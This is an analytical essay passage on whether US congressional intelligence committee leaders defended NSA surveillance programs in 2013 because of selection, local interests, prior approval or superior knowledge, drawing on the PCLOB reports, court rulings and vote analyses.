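Selection may matter more for the leaders than for ordinary members. The House Intelligence Committee's *Chairman Rogers Welcomes Ranking Member Ruppersberger* (2011) describes Rogers as a former FBI agent and Ruppersberger as a former prosecutor. The FBI was the agency that applied for the phone-records orders, so Rogers was likely to be sympathetic early on, but his background doesn't show what he thought of bulk collection before his first briefing on it.

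Because the program was secret, the best available clues to earlier views are votes on surveillance law. LegBranch's *How Can We Explain the Amash Vote to Defund the NSA?* (2013) analysed the House's 217–205 vote on 24 July 2013 to reject an amendment by Justin Amash, a Michigan Republican, that would have cut off money for the phone-records program. Of the members who voted, 135 had also voted on the Patriot Act in 2001. In that group, about 65% of the Act's supporters voted to keep the program, and about 85% of its opponents voted to end it. The earlier vote still predicted the later one after the analysis controlled for ideology, party and terms served.

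The author doubted that the 2001 vote had caused the 2013 vote, and thought it reflected policy views that the other variables had missed. If so, the link between the votes supports selection, because members voting on the Patriot Act in 2001 were not approving a phone-records program that almost none of them knew about. But the regression gave members who had not taken part in the 2001 vote the same score as those who had voted no, which makes the comparison less clear. It also did not separate intelligence committee members from the rest of the House.

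### Ruppersberger's district

Ruppersberger is the clearest case of an overseer with earlier ties to the NSA. His office's biography says he was the first Democratic freshman appointed to the House committee. He later chaired its subcommittee on technical and tactical intelligence, which had primary oversight of the NSA. His office's release announcing that appointment, *Technical Tactical Chairman*, noted that the NSA was Maryland's largest employer, with more than 20,000 workers. When Pelosi promoted him to ranking member in 2011, she cited his representing "the district that houses the NSA" as one of his qualifications.

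His office did not treat this as a conflict of interest. *Dutch's Committees*, a page about his later seats on the House Appropriations Committee, calls them "ideal match-ups" for a district that was home to the NSA and many intelligence contractors. Representatives are supposed to look after local employers, and ordinarily few voters would object, but he was also one of a handful of people whose job was to find fault with this employer on everyone else's behalf.

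When Ruppersberger told the June hearing that NSA workers were upset by what the public thought of them, he was speaking for constituents. He would have had reason to say the same even if he had never attended a classified briefing. He may also have identified with the agency, but that could have come from living in Maryland among so many of its employees rather than from his access to its secrets.

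A district with a stake in the NSA also does not necessarily have a stake in every NSA program. Ending the collection of phone records would have eliminated few jobs at Fort Meade, the army base where the agency has its headquarters. But the agency's reputation was at risk, and Ruppersberger mostly defended that. An explanation based on local interests is harder to apply to Feinstein or Rogers, whose voters in California and Michigan did not depend on the NSA to a comparable degree.

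### Staff from the agencies

Members rely heavily on committee staff, many of whom used to work for the agencies. Johnson and Wieder counted committee staffers from 2001 to 2017, leaving out clerks, administrators and spokespeople. They found more than 50 former intelligence employees among 132 Senate staffers and nearly 50 among 135 House staffers. Nine people had worked for both committees. More than 40 of the former intelligence employees came from the CIA.

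These figures are probably too low. The reporters relied on sources such as LinkedIn profiles, congressional records and obituaries, and in dozens of cases they could not find someone's earlier jobs. People who had worked on the committees gave higher estimates. Eric Chapman, a former Senate staffer, guessed half, and Mieke Eoyang guessed two-thirds to three-quarters of her House colleagues. An unnamed former staff director said "all but a couple" of his professional staff had come from the agencies.

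Most of the former intelligence employees on the committees' staffs had apparently resigned from their agencies rather than joining on loan, and the CIA said it did not let current employees serve there. Some staffers later left the committees to work for intelligence agencies. Steven Aftergood, who wrote about government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, thought that former intelligence employees brought expertise and a clearance but might also have a "narrow, compliant perspective", especially if they hoped to return. He found it hard to think of anyone who had joined an intelligence committee's staff after a career in civil liberties or government accountability.

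Committees also hire people who have worked for contractors. The Intercept's *Lobbyists for Spies Appointed To Oversee Spying* (2015) reported that the House committee's new staff director, Jeffrey Shockey, had lobbied for Boeing, Northrop Grumman and other defence companies. He was due more than $1.1 million for leaving his lobbying firm. The Senate committee's new deputy staff director, Robert Kadlec, had earned $451,000 the year before as a consultant to companies that included an NSA contractor. Both men took up their posts after the events of 2013, so their appointments cannot explain those events, but they show that a committee can acquire ties to an industry through hiring.

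None of this shows that former insiders are softer overseers. Nobody in these accounts compared their work with that of colleagues from elsewhere, and someone who has worked inside an agency may know better where to look for trouble. Mary Sturtevant, who complained frankly in a 1992 article about the Senate committee's dependence on the agencies, was herself a former intelligence employee. The main difficulty for the view that access changes overseers is that a staffer who spent ten years at the CIA may identify with it from her first day on the committee. Researchers who found her too friendly to the agency could easily blame the committee's briefings for an attitude she had brought with her.

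### What legislators gain from oversight

Zegart, a political scientist, argues that intelligence oversight is weak mainly because it does little to help members get re-elected. Voters give it little attention, and few interest groups follow it. Of the 25,189 groups in a 2008 directory, only 4% were concerned with foreign policy of any kind. Senators from Iowa learn about farming because their voters reward them for it, but she writes that there is "no Iowa equivalent for intelligence". Ruppersberger is an exception because his district came close to being such an equivalent. He joined the committee and stayed.

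She compared the intelligence committees with others and found that they did less and had less experienced members:

| Measure | Intelligence committee | Other committees |
|---|---|---|
| House hearings in 2005 | 23 | Energy and Commerce 77; Foreign Affairs 104 |
| Bills considered per year, Senate, 1985–2005 | 6 | Foreign Relations 118; Banking 161; Commerce 241 |
| Senate members with ten or more years on the committee, 1975–2008 | 15% | Armed Services 30%; Banking 31% |
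| House members with ten or more years on the committee | 5% | Armed Services 32%; Banking 23% |

Zegart acknowledges that counts of hearings and bills are crude measures of oversight, because a staffer's phone call or the threat of a hearing can stop a bad plan without leaving a record. The figures on experience are better evidence. Only two of the 535 members of the Congress elected in 2008 had ever worked in an intelligence agency, so most who joined the committee had to learn the subject there. Bob Graham, the former Senate chairman, said that learning the basics took half of an eight-year term.

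Zegart also doubts that fear of co-optation explains the term limits, because Congress never applied the same reasoning to the armed services committees, which presumably face a similar danger. She thinks the limits lasted because they let members move on to committees that do more for their voters. The Senate abolished its limit in an October 2004 resolution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*, while the House kept its own.

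Even an overseer who wants to be tough may lack the power. The intelligence committees recommend budgets, but the appropriations committees provide the money. Zegart describes a spy satellite program whose cost had risen from $5 billion to $9.5 billion. The Senate intelligence committee voted twice to kill it, with support from both parties, and the appropriators overruled the committee. The appropriators had little time to look closely. The Senate subcommittee that handled intelligence spending was responsible for $33.5 billion of the federal budget per member, and Senator Kit Bond said that it usually went through the entire intelligence bill in about twenty minutes. An outsider who saw only that the satellite survived would have thought the intelligence committee was captured, even though it had voted to kill the program.

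This explains neglect better than it explains vigorous defence. A legislator with nothing to gain from oversight can be expected to stay away, and many did. One staffer told Zegart that fewer than half of the members came in to read the classified material. But Feinstein and Rogers went on television to argue for the programs.

The defenders may have thought that defending the agencies was part of the job. Zegart interviewed more than eighty intelligence officials, legislators and staffers, who described four purposes of oversight, one of which was to inform the public of the vital role of secret agencies. She quotes a 1996 report in which the House intelligence committee said that intelligence had "no natural advocates in the public at large" and could count on basic support only from the executive branch and its congressional overseers. A chair who accepted that description would defend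 the NSA in a crisis whether or not she had come to feel part of it.

Party loyalty explains less. Bendix and Quirk note that members of the president's party tend to defend the executive branch rather than check it. That could account for Feinstein and Ruppersberger, who were Democrats under a Democratic president, but not for Rogers and Chambliss.

### Defence-industry donations and surveillance votes

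Much of the NSA's budget goes to private contractors, so contractors' campaign donations are another possible motive. MapLight, a nonprofit that tracks political money, compared donations to House members on each side of the Amash vote. The National Law Review's *House Members Voting to Continue National Security Agency's (NSA) Dragnet Surveillance* reports that members who voted to keep the phone-records program had received an average of $41,635 from the employees and political committees of defence companies in 2011 and 2012, compared with $18,765 for those who voted to end it.

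Howard McKeon alone does not explain the gap between the two sides' averages. McKeon, a California Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, had received $526,600, more than any other member, and voted to keep the program. Leaving him out would lower his side's average only to about $39,400.

A year later, the House voted to stop the NSA and CIA from paying for "back doors" in software and devices and from making warrantless searches of their data for Americans. MapLight's *As House Passes NSA Restrictions, Lawmakers Backed by Defense Industry Log Votes* (2014) found a similar pattern in that vote. Opponents of the restrictions had received an average of about $75,400 from the industry over three years, against $35,500 for supporters. This evidence is not fully independent of the earlier finding, because the House had mostly the same members and two of the three years of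 donations were the same.

*Wired* magazine reported that donations predicted the Amash vote better than party did. *Analysis of Amash Amendment Votes*, an unsigned re-analysis of MapLight's data, tested this claim with a logistic regression, which estimates how factors change the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. Among members of the same party, those who received ten times as much from the industry had odds of voting to keep the program that were about a third higher. Donations alone fit the votes only slightly better than party alone, and the two together left most of the variation in the votes unexplained.

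These figures do not show that money changed anyone's vote. Defence companies give to legislators who already support military spending, sit on committees that matter to the industry, or represent places where the companies have factories. These legislators would probably have favoured the NSA anyway. The re-analysis did not account for ideology, committee seats or districts, while LegBranch's regression included ideology but not donations. A better study would include all of these factors and check whether members' votes changed after they received the money.

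The Amash vote shows that people can support such a program without privileged access. The House intelligence committee had about twenty members, so at least nine in ten of the 217 who voted to keep the program were not committee members. This count does not show whether committee members supported the program more than similar colleagues did.

### Defending one's own approval

The four leaders of 2013 had another reason to defend the phone-records program because, as Bendix and Quirk describe, they had helped to keep it going. The Bush administration at first told only the party leaders in Congress and the top members of the intelligence committees about the program. From 2007 it informed the intelligence and judiciary committees fully and regularly. In February 2011, when Section 215 was about to expire, the Justice Department explained the bulk collection in letters addressed to Feinstein,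 Chambliss, Rogers and Ruppersberger by name. The Obama administration asked the committees to let every member of Congress read the explanation before voting.

Feinstein's committee did so, but Rogers's committee withheld the letter from many House Republicans, especially newly elected ones. Bendix and Quirk do not know why, but suggest Rogers may have feared the new members would vote no. Twelve days after the date of the letters, Rogers and Lamar Smith, the judiciary committee's chairman, told the House that Section 215 orders obtained the same kinds of documents as grand jury subpoenas. They did not mention that the NSA was using such orders to collect records of millions of calls a day. Congress later renewed the section until June 2015.

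By the time of the leak, therefore, attacks on the program also implicated the people who had vouched for it, because if it was unlawful or useless, they had failed to notice or had kept quiet. When Feinstein and Chambliss wrote in June 2013 that every member of Congress could have seen detailed information before each vote, they were defending their own conduct as well as the NSA's. Their claim was wrong about the House Republicans who could not read the 2011 letter.

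*And Congress Shall Know the Truth* (Grossman and Simon, 2008) points out that overseers of intelligence get little credit for routine checking and win public attention mainly when they correct a failure that somebody else has exposed. The leaders could not easily do that in 2013, because people would have asked why they had not acted sooner. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the Senate committee, had warned colleagues before the 2011 renewal that voters would one day ask them, "Did you know what this law actually permits?" He had the same access as Feinstein but the opposite record. He had objected in public as far as the secrecy rules allowed, so the leak vindicated him.

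Jim Sensenbrenner, a Wisconsin Republican who helped write the Patriot Act, had a record to defend, having pushed in 2011 to make Section 215 permanent. But after the leak he said he had attended no classified briefings and had not known about the program. According to Stanford CIS (2013), a centre at Stanford Law School that studies the internet, he then "vehemently supported" Amash's amendment, while Rogers urged the House to defeat it. Sensenbrenner could defend his law by saying the government had abused it, whereas the four leaders had known how the government was using it.

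This kind of stake comes from access, because nobody can knowingly approve a secret program without learning about it. But it differs from identifying with the agency. A leader could dislike the NSA, distrust its director, and still defend the phone-records program only because she did not want to admit a mistake. Her interest would cover only the programs she had approved, whereas an overseer who identified with the agency would tend to defend everything it did. Feinstein's attack on the NSA in October 2013, which spared the phone-records program, fits a stake better than identification.

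Newly appointed overseers can help distinguish identification with the agency from a stake in its programs, because they have the access but not the record. They should find it easier than their predecessors to criticise an old program, but both explanations predict this, since identification also takes time to develop. The timing of any later change would be more informative. If a new member becomes protective soon after her first vote to renew a program, a stake is the likelier explanation. If she grows steadily warmer toward the agency over several years without ever voting for the program, identification is likelier. Members who attended every briefing and voted against renewal also help separate the two explanations, because they had the contact without the stake.

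In 2013, Congress offered few examples of overseers with no earlier position to defend. The Republicans who joined the House committee at the start of 2011 had to vote on Section 215 within weeks, so they too had voting records on it by the time of the leak.

### The skeptic who softens

People who think access changes overseers have a good reply to the argument from selection. Selection can explain why friendly people join a committee, but not why someone who joined as a skeptic would later defend the agency, such as a critic of the NSA who is praising it five years after party leaders appointed her.

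The reply needs examples of skeptics who softened after gaining access, and the intelligence committee leaders of 2013 are not good ones. Rogers had worked for the FBI and Ruppersberger represented the NSA's home district, so neither looks like a former skeptic. Feinstein's case is more open, because she had no agency career and no local employer like Fort Meade. But counting her as a convert would require evidence that she had once been more critical of such programs.

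A skeptic who really has softened may have reasons other than a sense of belonging. The president may now come from her own party, as happened with Porter Goss. She may also have acquired a stake in a program. Suppose she demands stricter rules for it, the agency accepts some of them, and she votes for renewal. The program is then partly her work, which gives her a new reason to defend it. Proponents of the selection view have to concede that access changed her position in this case, even if it did not change her loyalties.

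The remedy depends on why overseers defend the programs they oversee. Appointing more skeptics would help if overseers are chosen because they already favor the programs. It would help less if overseers acquire a stake when they first approve a program, and Congress would then do better to have people who never approved the program review it. Neither remedy would be needed if a skeptic softened because the files showed that the stricter rules had worked.

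## The view that insiders defend programs because they know more

A skeptic who reads an agency's files and then defends the agency may have been persuaded by what she read. The defenders of 2013 explained their position this way. If they were right, neither loyalty nor an earlier vote is needed to explain what they said.

### What the critics had not seen

At the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing *Strengthening Privacy Rights and National Security* on 31 July 2013, John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, said that members who had followed the programs for years knew more than the public about how they worked, and that this had "helped give us confidence". He pointed out that 43 senators had arrived since 2007 and might not have had the same chance to learn about them. Feinstein, who also sat on the committee, said that her support rested on the intelligence she read regularly.

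They had some reason to think outsiders were misjudging the phone-records program. The government did not release the second court order, which restricted how the records could be used, until the day Cornyn spoke. Someone who had read only the order in the *Guardian* could easily imagine analysts browsing the nation's calls. Chris Inglis, the NSA's deputy director, had tried to correct this impression at Rogers's open hearing in June. According to the House Select Intelligence Committee's *Disclosure of National Security Agency Surveillance Programs* (2013), he said that only 22 people at the agency could approve a number for a search, and that they had approved fewer than 300 in 2012. He later told the Senate that those searches had produced twelve reports to the FBI, containing fewer than 500 telephone numbers in total.

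Defenders could also name many people who had reviewed the program. Deputy Attorney General James Cole told the Senate Judiciary Committee that 14 judges of the surveillance court had approved it on 34 occasions since 2006. Robert Litt, the top lawyer for the director of national intelligence, answered the objection that the records were not "relevant" to an investigation. He said the law often lets investigators take a large set of records to find the few they need, and that the limits on searching the records made this reasonable.

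Legislators also remembered the September 11 attacks. Early in 2000 the NSA had listened to calls between an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen and a man called Khalid, without knowing that he was phoning from San Diego. He was Khalid al-Mihdhar, who became one of the hijackers. Officials argued that a database of American call records would have shown where he was. The Center for Security Policy's *A Critique of the Recommendations* approvingly quotes Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, who wrote in December 2013 that the program "would likely have prevented 9/11". A legislator who had lived through that failure could want the gap closed without feeling any affection for the NSA.

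British overseers made a similar case. In July 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, under the former foreign secretary Sir Malcolm Rifkind, investigated the allegation that GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, had used PRISM to get round British law. The committee could check whether warrants existed, which journalists could not. It reported that a minister had already signed one in every case where GCHQ had sought information from the Americans, and it called the allegation unfounded. It said it would look further into whether the law itself was adequate.

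This view is reasonable and can be tested. If the leaders defended the programs because of what they knew, the facts they relied on should have held up when others saw the evidence.

### The fifty-four plots

General Alexander worded his claim with some care in June 2013. He told the House Select Intelligence Committee that the two programs had provided "critical leads" in more than fifty events, and that the Section 702 program had contributed to over 90% of them. At least ten of the events had involved threats inside the United States, he said, and the phone records had contributed in "the vast majority". He did not make clear whether he meant the vast majority of the ten or of the fifty.

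When the legislators overseeing the programs repeated the NSA's claim, they went further than the agency had. Ruppersberger had already placed many of the attacks on American soil. Bergen, Sterman and colleagues (2014) report in *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, a study for the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank, that Rogers told the House in July that the programs had "stopped and thwarted terrorist attacks both here and in Europe" 54 times. But the NSA's own chart, which Feinstein gave to the judiciary committee, placed only 13 of the 54 events in the United States, with 25 in Europe, 11 in Asia and five in Africa. The agencies had also counted any event in which either program "contributed to a success story".

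Patrick Leahy, the Vermont Democrat who chaired the judiciary committee, had read a classified list of the cases and was unimpressed. On 31 July he asked Inglis whether the phone records had been critical to preventing 54 plots. "No, sir," Inglis said. Thirteen of the plots had a link to the United States, and the phone records had helped in twelve of those cases. Leahy asked how many plots would have gone ahead without the records. Inglis thought this was the wrong way to judge a program that worked alongside others, but he offered one case that came close to meeting that test. Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego cab driver, had sent about $8,500 to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab.

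Sean Joyce, the FBI's deputy director, compared the program to the players who hit singles every day, whom a baseball team needs as well as its most valuable player. This was a reasonable defence of a modest tool, but in June the leaders had described the program as more than that. In October, under further questioning from Leahy, Alexander accepted that there were one or perhaps two such cases. Moalin had not planned an attack, so the agency had still not identified one that would have succeeded without the phone records.

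Two outside panels then reviewed the evidence. The President's Review Group, five people appointed by President Obama, reported in December 2013 that the phone records had not been "essential to preventing attacks" and that investigators could readily have obtained the same information in time with ordinary court orders. One member, the University of Chicago law professor Geoffrey Stone, recalls in *The NSA, the Metadata Program, and the FISC* that none of the twelve tips from 2012 helped to prevent a planned attack. Within days of the report, the four leaders of the intelligence committees issued a joint statement strongly disagreeing with the Review Group's recommendations.

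The most detailed study came a month later, in the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). The board (PCLOB) is an independent agency with five members from both parties. It examined the twelve cases on the list of 54 that involved phone records and sorted them by how the records had helped. Some cases fell into more than one category.

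| How phone records could help | Cases |
|---|---|
| Adding or confirming details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Showing that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Helping investigators rank leads in an urgent case | 4 |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Discovering that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Discovering a plot | 0 |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 |

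The board's majority could not find "a single instance involving a threat to the United States" in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome. Five of the twelve successes consisted of finding no American connection. If Inglis meant the same twelve, he was wrong to describe them all as plots with a link to the United States.

The subway case, which Rogers had cited on television as an example of the program at work, shows how the confusion arose. In September 2009 the NSA used the Section 702 program to intercept urgent emails from someone in the United States to an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan, asking how to mix explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi and followed him from Colorado to New York, where he learned he was being watched and abandoned his plan. The only new information from the phone records was a telephone number for an accomplice, Adis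 Medunjanin, whom the FBI already knew about. Agents arrested Medunjanin four months later. Rogers would have been roughly right if he meant the emails, but the argument that weekend was mostly about the phone records. In the case of David Headley, which Rogers and Feinstein had also cited, the phone records only confirmed what the FBI had found on its own.

Even the Moalin case was weaker evidence for bulk collection than it sounded. The FBI had investigated Moalin some years earlier and closed the file for lack of evidence, and his number was already linked to other open investigations. The NSA found him by watching one particular number in Somalia, so it might have found him just as well by asking telephone companies for records of calls to and from that number. Bergen and colleagues found in court records that the FBI waited about two months after the NSA's tip before it began listening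 to Moalin's calls, although officials often defended bulk collection as a way to save time.

They also tried to count successes without relying on the government's list. They collected public information on 225 people whom the United States had charged with jihadist terrorism offences since September 2001, or had killed before it could charge them, and asked what had set off each investigation. Phone records set off the investigations of at most four people (1.8%), Moalin and his associates. Section 702 accounted for ten people (4.4%), and tips from families and communities for 40 (17.8%). In 62 cases the public record did not reveal the method.

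Wittes (2014), in *A Critique of the New America Foundation’s Recent NSA Report*, objected that this was the wrong place to look. The NSA spies on foreigners abroad, and its best work may never lead to an American trial. Information can also matter long after an investigation has begun, and 24 of the 105 incidents in the data took place before the phone-records program had its legal basis in Section 215. These are serious objections to the figure for Section 702, which probably understates that program's value by a wide margin. They are weaker as a defense of the phone-records program, because it was meant to find terrorists' contacts inside the United States. PCLOB, which had the classified files and considered help at every stage of an investigation, also reached much the same conclusion about the phone records.

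The board's majority answered the remaining argument, from September 2001, by saying that the government had missed al-Mihdhar because its agencies did not share what they knew. By early 2000 the CIA knew about him and his American visa, but it neither put him on a watchlist nor told the FBI. The NSA already had the safe house's number and could have asked telephone companies who in the United States was calling it, without collecting everybody else's records.

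Some defenders fell back on comparing the program to a fire alarm, which people keep even if there has never been a fire. Stone found this argument reasonable. Neither of the two PCLOB members who voted against shutting the program down argued that the phone records had already stopped an attack. One of them, Rachel Brand, thought the program's value might become clear only when the country faced another large plot. Nothing in the record can disprove this, although the majority noted that the program had given no warning of three attempted attacks, on the New York subway, a Christmas Day airliner and Times Square. The other, Elisebeth Collins Cook, saw value in using the program to rank leads and rule out American connections, but she agreed that the government had not yet shown that the program, as it then stood, justified the risk to privacy.

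### The safeguards and the law

The leaders were right that strict rules governed the phone records, but for years the NSA had not followed them. According to the President's Review Group, the surveillance court learned in early 2009 that for two and a half years the NSA had checked incoming records against an "alert list" of telephone numbers, almost 90% of which did not meet the required standard of suspicion. Analysts had also searched the database for 2,373 foreign numbers without first establishing any suspicion. Judge Reggie Walton concluded that the privacy rules had "never functioned effectively". He thought the violations were unintentional, and Alexander conceded that nobody at the NSA had fully understood how the system worked. From March to September 2009 Walton made the agency seek the court's approval for each search.

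Brand answered that the government had reported these failures itself and that the court had made the NSA correct them long before any leak. That is fair, and the board's majority also found no sign of bad faith. But Cook wrote that officials had told the relevant committees about such mistakes, so the leaders probably knew this history when they praised the safeguards in June 2013 to listeners who didn't know it.

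Inglis's figure of fewer than 300 searches was accurate too, but it gave a poor idea of how many people the searches covered. The NSA could look up everyone who had been in contact with a suspicious number, then everyone in contact with those people, then everyone in contact with them. If each number has 100 contacts, the three steps reach 100, then 10,000, then a million numbers. The Review Group wrote that analysts seldom took the third step. But PCLOB's chairman, David Medine, told Congress that in 2012 the court had approved an automated system that put all the calls within three steps of every approved number into a separate store (*Statement of David Medine*, 2014).

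The weakest claim was that the courts had endorsed the program. The surveillance court had approved it 34 times by July 2013, but according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, no judge wrote an opinion explaining why Section 215 allowed it until that August, after the leak. The board concluded by three votes to two that the section did not allow it. The majority reasoned that the records had no connection to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them, and that if all of them counted as "relevant", the word meant nothing. It also found that the government was ordering companies to hand over new records every day, although the law covered records they already had, and that the law authorized the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain them. Brand and Cook thought the government's reading was reasonable, and Brand wanted to leave the question to the courts.

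The ordinary courts at first disagreed with each other. In December 2013 Judge Richard Leon in Washington found the program probably unconstitutional, and eleven days later Judge William Pauley in New York upheld it. Pauley largely accepted the government's account of the program's successes. Leon had read the government's statements about the same cases but saw no evidence that the database had ever stopped an attack because it was faster than other methods. An appeals court later set aside Leon's order because the plaintiffs had not shown that the NSA had collected their own records.

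In May 2015 the federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, overruled Pauley and held that Section 215 had never authorised bulk collection. It also rejected the argument that Congress had approved the program by renewing the section, since many members and all of the public had not known about it. In September 2020 the Ninth Circuit read the statute the same way in Moalin's appeal, and added that the program may well have been unconstitutional. It let his conviction stand because the phone records had not tainted the evidence at trial. The judges had read the classified file and wrote that if officials' public statements had created the impression that the records were important to his case, the file did not support that impression.

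By then Congress had ended bulk collection with the USA Freedom Act of June 2015, which left the records with the telephone companies and required the NSA to get a court order to search them. PCLOB later found that this replacement had cost about $100 million over four years and had twice given the FBI information it did not already have. In 2019 the NSA recommended dropping it, and the legal authority lapsed in March 2020. Stone suspects that the agency would have given up the original program years earlier if doing so had not looked like a victory for Snowden.

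In Britain, too, the overseers' factual claim held up better than their confidence in the law. In February 2015 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence agencies, ruled that Britain's arrangements for receiving PRISM material had been unlawful until the previous December because the rules protecting people's privacy had been secret. It did not find that GCHQ had evaded the warrants Rifkind's committee had checked.

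### Where the defenders fared better

In July 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published its second study, the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702*. The same five members had examined both programs, and this time the evidence favoured the NSA. According to The Washington Times (2014), the board found about 30 cases in which Section 702 had provided the first lead to an unknown terrorist or plot, and about 20 in which it had helped an existing investigation. The program had led to well over 100 arrests. About 15 of the plots were in the United States and 40 in other countries. PBS reported that the board considered the monitoring legal and reasonable.

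The board did not confirm the figure of 54, but the programs differed greatly, and Stone called the difference "night and day". The board was not surprised that a program whose targets were chosen individually yielded so much, and it found that more than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism drew on Section 702.

Nine years later, a PCLOB with different members still thought the program valuable. The majority cited its immense value to national security and did not urge Congress to end it, according to the Wall Street Journal's *US Spying Law Threatens Privacy* (2023). Officials said that about 60% of the intelligence in the president's daily briefing came at least partly from Section 702. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures how often analysts used the material, and some briefing items might have been nearly as good without it. The majority also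 wanted the surveillance court to approve searches of the database for Americans' communications, but two members objected. The defenders had been right that the program was useful, but the argument over its safeguards continued.

The best British evidence for their view came from David Anderson, a barrister who was then the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation. In 2016, while Parliament was debating a new surveillance law, ministers asked him whether the intelligence agencies needed their bulk powers. He and three colleagues with security clearance studied about 60 cases, questioned intelligence officers and checked their answers against internal documents. In each case they asked whether the agencies could have achieved the same result by other means. They often found that the alternatives would have been slower, more dangerous or more intrusive.

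Anderson concluded that the agencies had proved an operational case for intercepting communications in bulk, acquiring records of them in bulk, and holding large sets of personal data. He found a distinct but not yet proven case for a fourth power, hacking equipment on a large scale. He did not try to decide whether the powers were worth the loss of privacy.

One of the three powers closely resembled the NSA's phone-records program, so the American findings don't show that bulk phone records are useless everywhere. The British agencies could use their records for national security in general, while the NSA could search its database only for links to terrorism. The FBI also had other quick ways to get an individual suspect's records. An American overseer who had read Anderson's cases would still have needed evidence from the NSA's program before vouching for it.

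### Agreement and deference

Suppose a committee member had reviewed the Section 702 cases in 2013, found that some thirty investigations began with that program, and then defended it on television. She would have sounded much like Rogers, but the evidence would have supported her, so she would not have been deferring to the NSA. If she had then used the same cases to defend the collection of phone records, she would have been giving the NSA credit it had not earned.

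The leaders defended the two programs with nearly equal confidence, although the programs differed in how well they worked. This is the main problem with the view that the leaders were simply better informed. A defence based on the files should have been stronger for one program than for the other, as Stone's was. Leahy noticed the problem as soon as he had read the classified list. He agreed that it supported the Section 702 program, but said that it did "not do the same for Section 215". He and the two panels took each program separately and asked what would have happened without it.

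Section 702's strong record is not evidence that Ruppersberger had checked the cases he vouched for. But not everyone who kept supporting the phone-records program was deferring to the NSA. Brand had seen the evidence, accepted that the program had not yet stopped an attack, and still thought it worth keeping as insurance. That judgment depends on how much privacy to give up for a small chance of preventing a disaster, which a count of past cases cannot settle.

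Whether the plot claims held up is even weaker evidence of why the leaders made them. A chair could have exaggerated the phone records' value because of one-sided briefing, a stake in the program or loyalty to the NSA. An overseer devoted to the agency could still have been right about Section 702.

The leaders' response to the correction is slightly more informative. By December 2013 they had heard Inglis and Alexander reduce 54 plots to one case of fundraising, and they still rejected the Review Group's recommendations. Simple ignorance cannot explain that rejection, but they may have come to rely on Brand's insurance argument, which the correction did not affect.

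## Whether overseers change after they are let in

The four committee leaders held much the same position in December 2013 as in June, so their views in those months don't show whether access had changed them. Their earlier views and those of other people who learned the same secrets would be better evidence. The explanations make different predictions about both.

| Explanation | One overseer, before and after access | Several overseers with the same secrets |
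|---|---|---|
| Access changes overseers | She warms to the agency, even if the program is poor | They converge on defending the agency, most of all those with the most contact |
| Selection | She hardly moves | They keep the disagreements they arrived with |
| Stake | She becomes protective of a program after approving it | They divide according to who approved it |
| Insiders know more | She warms to good programs and cools on bad ones | They converge on what the files support |

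One-sided briefing makes the test harder, because an overseer who has seen only an agency's best cases is hard to tell from a well-informed defender until someone shows her the other cases.

### What it takes to prove capture

Scholars of business regulation have faced this problem for much longer. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads. Olney expected the commission to take "the business and railroad view of things" more and more as it aged. Scholars have often quoted his letter as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but as Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, it shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted. Most remarks about intelligence overseers "going native" have the same weakness, because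 they rest on impressions rather than any measurement of overseers' views.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, both professors at Harvard, set three requirements for anyone who alleges capture. The accuser must first define the public interest specifically enough that the definition could be proved wrong. She must then show that policy moved away from it and toward the regulated industry's interest. Finally, she must show that the industry acted deliberately to bring about this shift, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Carpenter and Moss admit that requiring intent will exclude some real cases, but they think false accusations are currently the bigger problem. Their definition is narrower than the one used so far, which could count a committee as captured even if it came to side with an agency without any pressure from the agency.

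Critics of the phone-records program can meet the first requirement fairly well. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that one way to identify the public interest is to look at the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. By that measure the program departed from the public interest, because two appeals courts later concluded that Section 215 did not allow it.

The second requirement is much harder to meet. It calls for evidence that the committees once held the NSA more closely to the law than they did in 2013. But the program was already running when most committee members learned of it, and there is no public sign that the committees as a whole ever resisted it. Their position may have been wrong from the start and never changed.

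Some evidence supports the third. The NSA supplied the misleading list of 54 events, and The Hill's *House rejects effort to curb NSA surveillance powers, 205-217* describes a "furious last-minute lobbying campaign" by the White House before the Amash vote. But the White House was lobbying the whole House, so the campaign is weak evidence about overseers in particular.

Even a close match between what an overseer does and what the overseen body wants does not prove capture. Carpenter's chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014) notes that the public's interest and the industry's may coincide. The Section 702 program worked, so shared interests probably explain much of the committees' support for it.

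Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. In strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a completely new regulator. In weak capture, special interests reduce the benefits of regulation, but the public still gains from it. A committee that gave the NSA too much credit but still made it report its violations would be at most weakly captured.

### Other people who learned the same secrets

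The best comparison is within the Senate committee. Ron Wyden had served on it since 2001, Mark Udall of Colorado since 2011, and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico only since January 2013. All three were Democrats who voted in October 2013 to end bulk collection and against Feinstein's bill. The next month they told a federal court that they had seen no evidence that bulk collection had produced anything of value that less intrusive methods could not have produced. At about the same time, Feinstein wrote that ending the program would substantially increase the risk of a catastrophic attack.

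The senators had access to the same files, so superior knowledge cannot explain both positions. Wyden also didn't grow friendlier to the program the longer he served, although identification would predict that. After twelve years on the committee, he voted the same way as Heinrich, who had been on it for ten months. But three dissenters on a committee of fifteen don't show that access has no effect, because they may have been unusually resistant to it.

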